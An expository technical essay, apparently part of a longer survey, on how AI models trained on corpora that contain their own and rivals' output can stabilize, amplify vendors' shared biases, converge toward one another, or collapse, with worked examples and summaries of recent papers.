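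Training on old data can also leave a model out of date even when its regret is small. Suppose the assistants had no influence and the human rate rose from 0.4 to 0.8 over the years. A model trained on the whole history would end near 0.6, well below the current rate. Its regret could still be small, because regret is measured against one fixed model, and every fixed model does badly when habits drift.

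The theorem above assumes that each round's data depend only on the models deployed in that round. Farina and Perdomo prove a similar result for a single learner whose data can depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. Their guarantee applies to the sequence of deployed models. Averaged over the rounds, no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower loss than the sequence did on the data that the sequence produced. This result suits a public corpus, which still contains the output of assistants that were withdrawn long ago.

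### What it gives vendors that deploy their latest model

A vendor releases its newest model rather than drawing one at random from its archive. Farina and Perdomo reply that a guarantee of stability requires randomizing, because a single stable model may not exist or may be infeasible to find. They also argue that randomizing can be practical. For example, a school system could give each student a prediction from a randomly drawn model, and each student would react only to that prediction.

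Coding assistants fit this less well. If maintainers react to how often A appears overall, then serving different models to different users at the same time produces a single blended rate, and maintainers react to that. In the threshold example, if half the users have a model that always writes A and half have one that never does, the blended rate is exactly ½ and the data are all A. To get the mixture in the theorem, a vendor would have to alternate between the two models over time. With several vendors, all of them would also have to return to the same past round together, and competitors have no obvious way to arrange that.

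Without any randomizing, low regret guarantees only that no vendor would have done much better over the releases so far with one fixed model. A vendor can't infer from this whether its current model fits the corpus that model is now creating.

Large neural networks also lack a regret guarantee, since the known guarantees assume convex losses. Without convexity, stability on average can be impossible. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, construct a loss for which no mixture of models comes within ¼ of being stable. In their example the data always equal the model's own prediction, and the loss, 1 − (z − x)², is greatest when the prediction is right. No one would train an assistant with this loss, and common training losses are convex in the prediction, even if not in the network's weights. The counterexample therefore rules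 out a guarantee for all losses but does not show that language models would fail to stabilize on average.

The proof uses only the regret that occurred, so a vendor with an archive of its models and crawls could check whether its own regret was low. It could score each old model on the first crawl after that model's release, then compare the total with that of a single model trained on all the crawls. If the single model did clearly better, the vendor's regret was high. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence that regret was low, because training may have missed a better fixed model.

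Vendors can have low regret even if the corpus never settles, as the threshold example shows. The definition also ignores the order of the releases, so a cycle and irregular wandering can give the same mixture. But it excludes some cycles. With the strong avoidance described in the previous section, vendors that trained only on the newest corpus ended up alternating between 0.81 and 0.37. A model fixed at 0.59 would have lowered their average loss by about 0.07, so that cycle is not a stable mixture.

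The theorem also does not select among equilibria. If assistants always write their more probable option, vendors have no regret whether they stay at 0.8 or at 0.3.

### Reaching stability in fewer releases

In the same paper on deployments, Farina and Perdomo address this slowness, noting that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their procedure finds a mixture that is stable to within τ in roughly d·log(1/τ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. Earlier methods needed a number of deployments that grew as a power of 1/τ. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when τ is below about 1/d.

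The procedure deploys a model, measures the average slope of the loss on the resulting data, and uses the slope to discard the part of the parameter space on the uphill side. It then deploys a model from the middle of what is left. Once the remaining region is small enough, it stops deploying and uses the recorded slopes to calculate each deployed model's weight in the mixture.

With one parameter, this procedure amounts to repeatedly halving the search interval. In the threshold example, it tries ½, ¾, ⅝, 9/16 and so on. After ten releases, an equal mixture of ½ and the latest model is stable to within about 0.0002, compared with 0.097 for ten rounds of training on the whole history.

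If ρ is at most 1, a single model can replace the mixture. Farina and Perdomo prove that the average of the models in the mixture is then stable, provided the mixture meets a slightly stronger condition, which their procedure can ensure. The procedure does not need more deployments as ρ approaches 1, whereas plain retraining needs more and more. For a lone vendor with an assistant share of 0.9, halving the range of possible stable rates with each release would narrow it to less than a tenth of its original width in four releases, while retraining needs about 22 to shrink its error that much.

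The factor d is prohibitive for real assistants, since a network with a billion parameters would need billions of releases. The vendor would also have to release models chosen for what they reveal about the corpus, whether or not customers liked them. The result also covers only a single learner, and Farina and Perdomo leave the multiplayer case to future work. One difficulty there is that each vendor would calculate its own weights for the past rounds, but a joint mixture needs one set of weights for all vendors.

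### Stable models that perform badly

A stable average may still be a poor one. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that in some cases a stable model comes close to the lowest loss available. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, gave an example with ρ between ½ and 1 where retraining converges, as the theory predicts, but to the model with the highest loss once its effect on the data is counted. The gap between that loss and the lowest available can be arbitrarily large if the parameters have a wide enough range.

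The running example has the same threshold. Suppose people are evenly split between the conventions, so h = 0.5, and a single vendor has an assistant share of 0.6. Retraining settles at a rate of 0.5, where the average loss is 0.125, but every other rate gives a lower loss. For example, if the assistant always wrote A, the corpus would be 80% A and the loss would be 0.100.

The vendor's data would not reveal this, because the stable model gives A a probability of ½ and A occurs half the time. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that such accuracy is always attainable when predictions affect outcomes but not the features used to make the predictions, however abruptly the outcomes respond. He also shows that a predictor can pass every calibration test while explaining none of the variation in outcomes and having the highest possible loss.

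In the threshold example, by contrast, the models settle at the rate with the lowest loss. Farina and Perdomo regard the question of when stability and good performance coincide as an important open problem.

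## How biases that vendors share are amplified

The running example has so far assumed that retraining fits each model to its corpus without systematic error. In practice, vendors also tune their models after the initial training to be helpful, concise or safe, and this tuning can make an assistant favor one convention regardless of how often the corpus uses it. If several vendors' tuning favors the same convention, their assistants' output shifts the corpus toward it. At the next retraining, each model learns from the shifted corpus, and its vendor's tuning moves it further toward that convention.

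### A constant tilt

Let the tilt bᵢ be a constant amount by which vendor i's training pushes its model away from the corpus rate. Each round of retraining then sets

xᵢ = m + bᵢ

which is what a vendor would get by subtracting bᵢ·xᵢ from the running example's loss, ½(z − xᵢ)². Write b̄ for the average tilt weighted by usage share, w₁b₁ + … + wₙbₙ. The assistants' average rate is m + b̄, so at a stable equilibrium m = (1 − s)h + s(m + b̄), and therefore

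m = h + s·b̄/(1 − s)

If every vendor has the same tilt b, every model settles at h + b/(1 − s). A common tilt of 0.05 puts the models 0.10 above the human rate at s = 0.5 and 0.25 above it at s = 0.8. In the second case, with h = 0.6, people writing unaided choose pathlib 60% of the time and the assistants choose it 85%.

The excess builds up over several releases. At s = 0.8, models that start at the human rate are 0.05 above it after the first tilted retraining. Their output raises the rate in the next corpus by 0.04, so the next models are 0.09 above the human rate, and the ones after that are 0.122 above. Each addition is 0.8 times the one before, so the excess approaches 0.25, five times the original tilt.

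The tilt does not affect convergence. It adds the same constant wherever the models start, so the distance between two possible paths still shrinks by a factor of s per round. The loop therefore amplifies the tilt while converging, and a higher assistant share makes it converge more slowly and end further from the human rate. A vendor would have trouble noticing the amplification. If it compares each new model with that model's training data, it finds a difference of 0.05 every time, not the eventual gap of 0.25 from the human rate.

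Amplification can also be useful. If convention A is the safe way to build a database query, a small push towards it that the vendors share has a large effect. The formula stops working near the ends of the range, because a rate must lie between 0 and 1. At s = 0.9 and h = 0.6, for example, it gives the models a rate of 1.1.

### Vendors with different tilts

If two equal vendors have tilts of +0.05 and −0.05, b̄ is zero and the corpus stays at the human rate. The tilts cancel in the corpus but persist in the models, one of which sits 0.05 above the human rate and the other 0.05 below. With unequal usage, the larger vendor's tilt prevails:

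| Tilts | Usage shares | s | Corpus rate relative to h | Model rates relative to h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05, +0.05 | any | 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.10, +0.10 |
| +0.05, +0.05 | any | 0.8 | +0.20 | +0.25, +0.25 |
| +0.05, −0.05 | 50%, 50% | any | 0 | +0.05, −0.05 |
| +0.05, −0.05 | 80%, 20% | 0.5 | +0.03 | +0.08, −0.02 |
| +0.05, −0.05 | 80%, 20% | 0.8 | +0.12 | +0.17, +0.07 |

In the last row, the small vendor's training pushes against A, but its model still uses A more often than people do because its rival wrote so much of the corpus. The gap between the two models is 0.10 in every row with opposite tilts, whatever the assistant share. Training on a shared corpus moves the models in the same direction but does not change the difference between their tilts.

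Real assistants choose among thousands of conventions, and two vendors' tilts may be in the same direction on some and in opposite directions on others. Suppose n equal vendors have tilts of typical size σ that average zero over all conventions, with correlation r between any two vendors. The average tilt b̄ then has typical size σ√[(1 + (n − 1)r)/n]. For ten vendors, this is 0.32σ if their tilts are unrelated and 0.68σ if r = 0.4. As more vendors are added, it shrinks toward zero if their tilts are unrelated, but never falls below 0.63σ if r = 0.4. The amount of amplification therefore depends heavily on how closely real vendors' tilts agree.

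### Shared data or shared tilt

Models from different vendors would give similar answers if they had learned from the same corpus, even with no tilt at all, so the many studies that find such similarity don't establish a common tilt. A habit that comes from human text is part of h, and the loop reproduces it at its original rate. The multiplier 1/(1 − s) applies only when training departs from the data in the same way every round.

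The dispute over *Artificial Hivemind*, a well-known study by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), is about this difference. The study collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It compared the answers using embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts on similar themes get similar lists. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models.

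Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will resemble one another anyway. Between 20% and 32% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity even when they expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the effect. In a new sample of 750 metaphors for time, from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how often people make it now. The figure could therefore reflect a human rate near 80% with no tilt, or a lower human rate with a tilt that the models share.

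Comparisons with people suggest that models share habits beyond those they have in common with people, though the results are mixed. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett gave models and people standard creativity tests and found the models' answers much more alike than the people's. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.72 between models but only 0.47 between models and people. However, in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 37 models simulating survey respondents matched one another about as well as the median model matched real respondents (0.73 and 0.71, though the scores are not strictly comparable).

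The most direct test for a tilt is to compare a model's output with its training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Wu and co-authors that did this for code. The models' code varied less than the code in their training sets, and models tuned on human feedback lost more variety. This is good evidence that coding assistants have tilts, but it doesn't establish that different vendors' tilts match.

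### Correlated errors

Agreement between models is easier to interpret when questions have known answers, because researchers can exclude the cases where both models are right. Kim and colleagues studied 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

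Having the same vendor raised this agreement by only about seven percentage points on the first leaderboard and two on the second, so a shared vendor does not explain most of it. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because both people and models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others.

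Later work finds the same pattern in narrower fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini.

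A tilt also has a direction, which these measures don't capture. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "Yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Their probabilities were too high by an average of 0.118, 0.071 and 0.140, respectively. These errors are measured against actual events, not against the training text, which may also overstate how often predicted events happen. Spiro also reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, but this is hard to interpret because the errors on each question are calculated by subtracting the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

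Spiro concludes that the models' biases came from humans. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters' errors across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. Five data points are weak evidence, but if Spiro is right, much of the shared error belongs in h, and the loop would preserve it without making it worse.

### Possible causes of a common tilt

The most obvious thing vendors share is a common archive. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' generated outputs?*, reviewed published accounts of training data and found substantial overlap. For example, GPT, Llama and PaLM models all trained on Wikipedia and collections of books. By itself, a shared archive gives vendors a common h but no tilt. It can produce a common tilt if models exaggerate whatever is already frequent, because vendors with the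 same data then exaggerate the same things.

Translation systems exaggerate in this way. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which systems disproportionately translated the English "president" as the masculine *président*. When the researchers repeatedly trained systems on generated text, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared.

In the running example, a temperature setting below 1 has a similar effect. Suppose all assistants sample at a temperature of 0.8, with h = 0.6 and s = 0.5. A model that has learned a rate of 0.6 then writes A 62.4% of the time, a tilt of 0.024. The tilt grows as the corpus becomes more one-sided, so the assistants settle at writing A about 66% of the time, compared with 64.8% if the tilt had stayed at 0.024.

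Similar preference training could also make vendors' models more alike. Most vendors tune their models on judgments of which answer is better, and the people judging may have similar tastes. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two open training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, stage by stage. The embedding distance between the two pipelines' answers fell from 0.252 after training on example answers to 0.172 after training on preferences. The answers' wording also became more similar, but their opening and closing phrases became less similar. Both pipelines come from the Allen Institute for AI, so competitors' tuning may have less in common.

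Tuning can also set a vendor apart. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers and scored how unusual their choices were. One version of DeepSeek's V3 was conformist, scoring 1.61, while a later version scored 3.23, the third most unusual result. The study attributes the difference to training that came after the base model.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of open-weight models, even though their makers use much the same web data. This suggests that leading models share errors partly because of something besides web text, possibly their tuning or simply their level of ability. The study does not identify the cause, and the contrast between the groups was smaller on a second benchmark.

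A vendor can acquire a tilt by training on another vendor's output. Suppose vendor 2 has no tilt of its own but also trains on vendor 1's output, which moves its model a fraction c of the way from the corpus rate m to vendor 1's rate, m + b₁. Its model settles at m + c·b₁, a tilt of c·b₁. With equal usage, b₁ = 0.05 and c = 0.4, the average tilt rises from 0.025 to 0.035. At s = 0.8, this raises the corpus's excess over the human rate from 0.10 to 0.14. Jiang and colleagues mention synthetic training data as a possible reason for the similarities they found, but they did not test it.

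Vendors that compete for the same users may also tune their assistants towards what those users accept. Users can create a common tilt even if the vendors do not. If users keep suggestions of A 20% more often than suggestions of B, and a model suggests A 60% of the time, then 64% of the assistant-written cases in published code use A. The effect on the corpus is the same as if every vendor had a tilt of about 0.04.

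If shared biases were being amplified, successive generations of models should drift in the same direction. Qiu and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, one per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between families fell by 10%, and *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) likewise found families converging in meaning over three years. But the distance between families changed significantly on 21 measures, and on 14 of those it grew. The difference in vocabulary richness grew by 78%, and the difference in closing phrases by 169%.

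This is roughly what one would expect if vendors shared tilts in broad content but each had its own tilts in phrasing. The corpus would amplify the content tilts and average out the phrasing tilts, though the phrasing tilts would survive in the models. However, the models' sizes and architectures also changed over these years, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on a shared corpus.

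### When users can switch

The calculations above keep usage shares fixed. If every vendor has the same tilt, letting users switch between assistants makes no difference, because b̄ is the same for any set of shares.

Suppose users prefer the assistant whose rate is closest to the human rate. In the market split 80 to 20 at s = 0.5, that is the smaller vendor's assistant, which is 0.02 below the human rate while its rival is 0.08 above. As users move to the smaller vendor, the average tilt falls. They stop moving when the shares are equal and both models are 0.05 from the human rate, so switching has removed the distortion from the corpus.

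An untilted newcomer finds it harder to compete when its rivals share a tilt. At s = 0.8 and a common tilt of 0.05, the corpus is 0.20 above the human rate and the rivals' models are 0.25 above it. The newcomer's model matches the corpus, so it inherits most of the distortion its rivals have caused and improves on them by only 0.05. If users noticed even this small difference and kept switching, the amplification would eventually disappear.

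Users may instead compare assistants with the corpus rate. For example, a developer who adds to an existing project may want code that matches the surrounding files. An assistant's distance from the corpus rate is the size of its tilt, so tilts of +0.05 and −0.05 are equally good by this standard, and users have no reason to correct an 80 to 20 split. If users like what the tilt produces, such as confident or flattering prose, they will favor whichever vendor has more of it. Suppose two vendors have equal shares and tilts of 0.05 and 0.10, with s = 0.5. If all users move to the more tilted vendor, the corpus's excess rises from 0.075 to 0.10.

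Competition can also reward being different. Kim and colleagues summarize a game that Raghavan (2024) analyzed, in which players gain both from accuracy and from differing from their rivals. A player may then do better with a noisier model, or with one its rivals don't use, than with the most accurate one available. This seems plausible for advertising copy, where a customer wants to stand out, but less so for code that builds a file path.

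### Faithful sampling

Taori and Hashimoto (2022) analyzed amplification for a single model in *Data Feedback Loops*. They imagine photographs of health workers that don't show whether each person is a doctor or a nurse, and two thirds of the existing labels are "nurse". A classifier that always picks the more likely label calls everyone a nurse, which raises the proportion of "nurse" labels when its output enters the next training set. A classifier that samples, labeling a random two thirds "nurse", leaves the proportion unchanged.

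Their training set is a pool like the one Hardt analyzes, which keeps everything and gains human and generated examples each round. They call a training method consistently calibrated if the average bias of the model's output always stays within some error δ of the bias in its training data. If s is the generated fraction of the additions, and δ does not grow as the dataset does, they prove that the model's bias never moves further from the human level than

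δ/(1 − s)

This bound is the multiplier for a common tilt, with δ in place of b. A model with a constant tilt of δ approaches it slowly, because the old data stay in the pool. In the running example with s = 0.8, if the pool starts with only human text, a tilt of 0.05 puts the model about 0.12 above the human rate by the time the pool has grown tenfold. The gap eventually approaches 0.25. For several vendors, replacing δ with a usage-weighted average of their errors gives a bound on the bias of their combined output. This bound ignores the direction of the errors, so it is much too high when the vendors' tilts cancel.

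Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop on three tasks. In the first, half of the images showed dogs, and the dataset grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images over 90 rounds. The fraction that the classifier labeled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models labeled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when they labeled half. This classifier behaved much like a sampler, and its accuracy improved as the dataset grew.

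The second task was much less stable. In its photographs of activities where 60% to 80% of the people were labeled "female", about 70% of people overall had that label, but the first model already predicted it for 90%. After 16 rounds, the retrained models predicted it for 97% when 80% of the added data was generated, and for 95% when half was. For activities with mostly male labels, the models came to predict "male" more often. Because the two changes went in opposite directions, an average over all the activities could have hidden both.

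For text, they trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to complete sentences, and the model generated 80% of the data added in each round. They tested nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable next words, and beam search, which looks for the most probable completion overall. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam-search figure exceeded the theoretical bound, probably because beam search wasn't guaranteed to be calibrated.

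Training beam-search models five times as long, until they nearly memorized the data, reduced the final number of quotation marks to 0.8. But a vendor would not accept this, because it also raised the models' perplexity on new text, a measure of how badly they predict it, from 32 to 599.

Sampling at a temperature of 1 is an easier remedy, but it removes only the tilt that arises when a model turns its probabilities into text. If tuning has changed the probabilities themselves, the sampled text will still reflect that change.

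### Removing assistant text from the corpus

Vendors can also reduce the assistant share of their training text. The multiplier 1/(1 − s) equals 1 plus the ratio of assistant-written to human-written text. At s = 0.8 the ratio is 4, so the multiplier is 5. If every vendor discards half of the assistant text, the ratio falls to 2 and the multiplier to 3. A common tilt of 0.05 then puts the models 0.15 above the human rate instead of 0.25. Retraining also converges faster, because the assistant share falls to two thirds. If vendors mistakenly discard 10% of the human text as well, the multiplier is about 3.2.

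A vendor that filters alone also helps its rivals. With two equal vendors, the filtering vendor's model ends up 0.175 above the human rate, and its rival's excess over that rate falls from 0.25 to 0.20 even though the rival does no filtering.

A vendor can recognize its own output by watermarking it. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began watermarking machine translations because they worried about training on them. If two equal vendors each remove all of their own output and none of the other's, the multiplier again falls to 3. With ten equal vendors, the same policy lowers it only to 4.6, because most of the assistant text each one collects comes from competitors.

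All of this assumes that the filter catches A and B equally well. Suppose it discards 40% of assistant text that uses A and 60% of assistant text that uses B, perhaps because its makers tested it on older assistants that favored B. With h = 0.6, s = 0.8 and a common tilt of 0.05, the models settle at 0.86, slightly worse than the 0.85 they would reach without a filter. If the percentages are swapped, the models settle at 0.55, below the human rate. Vendors that all used the same filter would share its bias as well as the tilt.

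## Experiments with several models trained on one another's output

Most of the theory so far assumes that each vendor fits its model exactly to an unlimited corpus. Real training uses finite samples and imperfect fits, and the resulting errors can build up when one generation's output becomes the next generation's data. Researchers first studied this in single models. More recently, a few groups have trained several small models on a common pool of output.

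### Model collapse in one model

Model collapse is the loss of quality and of rare content when models train repeatedly on generated data. *Context Collapse* (2026) credits the term to Shumailov and co-authors and describes the process in stages. At first, models produce rare patterns less often than they should, while their average performance looks stable. Over later generations, their output becomes less varied and contains more factual errors, and in extreme cases it becomes nonsense.

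The running example shows how rare content disappears. Suppose a third convention for building file paths accounts for 1% of code, and each model learns from 100 examples that the previous model wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 examples uses it. A model that fits such a sample exactly never uses the convention, so later models cannot recover it. At an assistant share of 1, every model rate was stable with unlimited data, but with finite samples the rate wanders until only one convention remains.

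Human text limits this wandering. If models generate a fraction s of each new corpus and people write the rest, each round keeps a fraction s of the old error and adds new error. The variance of the model rate levels off at 1/(1 − s²) times the variance from a single round of sampling. This factor is 1.3 at s = 0.5 and 5.3 at s = 0.9.

Keeping old data also helps. Vu and colleagues recount that several groups found the error stayed bounded when trainers added generated data to the original data instead of replacing it. The simplest case is a model that estimates an average from a pool of equal batches. The first batch contributes one unit of variance. The second is half the pool, so its sampling error counts half as much and adds only 1/4 of a unit. The third adds 1/9, and so on. The total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 units. If each batch replaced the last, every round would add a full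 unit and the total would grow without limit.

Experiments differ on how well model collapse can be prevented. *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2024) describes one study in which human data delayed collapse without preventing it, and another in which only a continually growing dataset preserved diversity, for up to 50 generations. In the paper's own simulations, collapsing models put increasing probability on a few next words and became worse at common-sense inference. Training on the documents most predictable to a model worsened the collapse, while training on the least predictable ones reduced it, even without knowing which documents people had written.

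### Private, public and generated data

In most of this work, each model trains only on its own output. Vu and colleagues analyze K vendors that publish generated data to a common pool. Each vendor also has private real data, and all of them share a public real dataset from before the loop began. In every round each model contributes to the pool, and each vendor then retrains with these weights:

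- (1 − α)β on its private real data
- (1 − α)(1 − β) on the shared real data
- α on the newly generated data

So α plays the part of the assistant share s, and β is the private fraction of the real data.

For the mathematics, they use linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by multiplying each feature of the input by a coefficient and adding up the results. If θₜ lists the coefficients of all the vendors' models after round t, then

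θₜ = P · (estimates from the real data) + Q · θₜ₋₁ + noise

The matrix P gives the weight of the real data, and Q gives the weight of the previous models. The mean and variance of θₜ converge if every eigenvalue of Q is below 1 in absolute value. Hardt gives the same kind of condition for a retraining map. Vu and colleagues prove that the condition on Q holds for every α below 1 if the generated examples cover the same inputs, in the same proportions, as each vendor's private data. At α = 1, the variance grows by a constant amount each round. If the model has one coefficient and all vendors have the same inputs, the largest eigenvalue of Q is α, which corresponds to the eigenvalue s in the running example.

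The analysis also shows how a vendor can learn something that its own data do not contain. Suppose the true value of one coefficient is 1, and only vendor 2 has real data about that feature. Vendor 1 starts with an estimate of 0 and vendor 2 with an estimate of 1. Both generate examples that involve the feature, and α = 0.5. After one round, vendor 1 adopts the average of the pool, 0.5, because it has no real data about the feature. Vendor 2 combines the pool with its own data, and its estimate falls to 0.75. Both estimates then rise, reaching 0.96 and 0.98 after ten rounds.

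Vendor 1 has learned almost the right answer from generated data alone, though vendor 2's model temporarily became less accurate. The two models have also become nearly identical. In simulations of four models, Vu and colleagues found that a small or moderate α gave lower errors than no exchange, and that the improvement was greatest when the vendors' real data differed most.

This result assumes that everyone's data come from the same true coefficients, so it applies better to facts about how a library works than to matters of taste. If one vendor's users prefer pathlib and another's prefer os.path, there is no single correct rate of pathlib use to recover, and training on each other's output only moves each model towards the other.

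### Three models on science and mathematics

Vu and colleagues then ran the loop with three copies of OPT-350m, an open language model from Facebook with 350 million parameters. One copy had a private dataset of physics, chemistry and biology questions, another of grade-school science questions, and the third of grade-school mathematics problems. The shared real data came from a collection of books. In each of 15 generations, every model completed prompts from its own private dataset, and all three then trained on samples of 12,500 examples drawn from the mixture above. The researchers set α and β to 0, 0.5 or 1.

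The researchers measured each model's loss on all the tasks. In one example, without exchange, one model had a loss of about 3 on another's task, while the model that specialized in that task had a loss of about 2. With α = 0.5, the first model's loss on that task fell to about 2. Each of the two science datasets also helped the model trained on the other when β was above 0. As the theory predicted, performance got worse as α approached 1.

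Vu and colleagues call the equal losses homogenization, but they did not compare the wording or content of the models' output. Two models can have the same loss on a test and still give different answers, so the evidence for homogenization is limited. Some of the benefit may have come from real text. If the prompts stayed in the generated examples, each model trained on real questions from its rivals' private datasets as well as its rivals' answers.

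### One model or several

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether it is better to train one model on everything or several models on parts of it. They divided a fixed amount of text from Wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the same small model. In each round, the models wrote continuations of passages from their original shares. The researchers pooled the continuations, shuffled them, and divided them equally among the models for the next round of training.

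Each model's score was its perplexity (lower is better) on human-written test articles that none of the models had trained on. The main experiment lasted ten rounds and used models from two families, OPT-125m and GPT-2, each with about 125 million parameters.

A single model did best at first because it had trained on all the real text, but its perplexity then rose quickly. Judged by average perplexity over all rounds so far, it remained the best choice for only three rounds with OPT and two with GPT-2. Over ten rounds, a group of four models had the lowest average perplexity with both OPT and GPT-2. The group of 16 started badly because each of its models had seen only a sixteenth of the text, but it improved as the rounds went on. In a 20-round run with OPT, the best number of models continued to rise.

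The effect was stronger with larger models. When Hodel and West used models with about 350 million parameters, single models and pairs collapsed faster, and the best number of models over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16. Adding data had less consistent results. It raised the best number for the larger OPT model over shorter horizons, but lowered it for GPT-2 when the model size stayed the same.

They also tried two changes that earlier work had found helpful. The first replaced 10% of the generated text with original Wikitext2 text in every round. This lowered perplexity, most of all for the single model, but hardly changed the best number of models. The second replaced the main experiment's beam search, which had made repetition worse in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment, with random sampling. At a temperature of 1, random sampling slightly helped the single model and slightly harmed larger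 groups. At a temperature of 2, the larger groups did much worse. The best number of models again changed little.

### Why several models did better

The running example would not predict this advantage. If several models divide a fixed sample of pathlib and os.path choices, each model estimates the rate less precisely, but the average of their estimates equals the rate a single model would learn from the whole sample. The next corpus therefore has the same expected composition either way. The benefit must come from something the example leaves out, such as overfitting or beam search's tendency to repeat itself.

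Hodel and West propose that generated data helps a model only if it is closer to the truth than the model is. A model's own output contains little that is new to it, but another model's output may contain something it has lost or never learned. They also point to a second cause, unrelated to exchange, which is that a model in a group of 16 trains on only a sixteenth as much generated text per round, so the text does less damage once it has become harmful.

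The main experiment cannot separate these two causes because the number of models and the amount of text per model always change together. Two models from different families, OPT and GPT-2, had lower perplexity than two from the same family, with the same amount of training text per model. Two models that started from different parts of Wikitext2 also did better than two that started from the same part, but the first pair had twice as much original text in total. Adding similar models did not prevent collapse. Differences between models therefore seem to help, though probably less than the main results suggest.

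These results do not mean that a market with 16 assistants is safer than one with two. Real vendors mostly train on overlapping public sources, so they would be more like the similar models in the last comparison. A new entrant also would not normally reduce how much data its competitors use.

### When vendors train on different rivals

In both experiments, every model takes training data from the same pool. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) let each model have its own sources. They represent the models as points in a network, where the weight wᵢⱼ of a link is the fraction of model i's generated training data that comes from model j.

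Model i gives its real data a weight of 1 and its generated data a weight of λᵢ, so its assistant share is λᵢ/(1 + λᵢ). Wei and colleagues calculate an amplification factor for each model, which is an upper bound on how strongly retraining passes on a disturbance in the models it learns from. Multiplying each row of the link weights by that model's factor gives a matrix. If an equilibrium exists and all the matrix's eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, the models return to equilibrium after any small disturbance. In the running example, the amplification factor is the assistant share.

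The loops in the network matter most. Suppose two vendors train only on human text and each other's output, with assistant shares of 0.9 and 0.2. A disturbance passes through both vendors before it returns, so it is multiplied by an average of √(0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.42, per round. The vendor with plenty of human text therefore stabilizes the one with very little. If one vendor distils a rival's model but the rival never trains on the result, there is no loop between them and the copying adds no feedback.

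Wei and colleagues also derive a limit on how different the models can be at equilibrium. They find that training on one another's output makes the models more alike, as it did in the running example for vendors that filtered their human data differently. Their experiments on artificial clusters of points and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, agreed with the theory, but they did not test it on text or code.

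### Shared text without retraining

In two further studies, models read one another's output but are not retrained, so the studies provide no direct evidence about training on a shared corpus. They do show how quickly models can become similar just by reading the same text.

In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) used a shared database as a stand-in for the internet. It began with 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters, from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, each read a random half of the database and wrote one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects. One answer from each model went into the database, and the process repeated 60 times. By the end, the human posts made up only 10% of the database.

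At every step, the researchers collected 40 answers from each model, turned them into embeddings, and measured the distances between the models' average embeddings. A combined measure of these distances fell from about 20 to about 5. At first the models wrote about different things, such as interest rates and companies adopting cryptocurrency. By the last step, all three predicted continued mainstream adoption with market volatility and security concerns, in almost the same words. Each model's own answers also became much less varied.

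The study did not include a comparison in which the database grew with new human posts. The models read about ten posts each at the start and about a hundred at the end, so some of the convergence may have come from reading larger and more representative samples. The paper also proves convergence for a much simpler system of statistical models. Under assumptions that include a pool with no human data, each step reduces the expected gap between two models to about 37% of its previous size. Wang and colleagues do not regard the convergence as good or bad in itself, and they did not measure whether the answers became more accurate.

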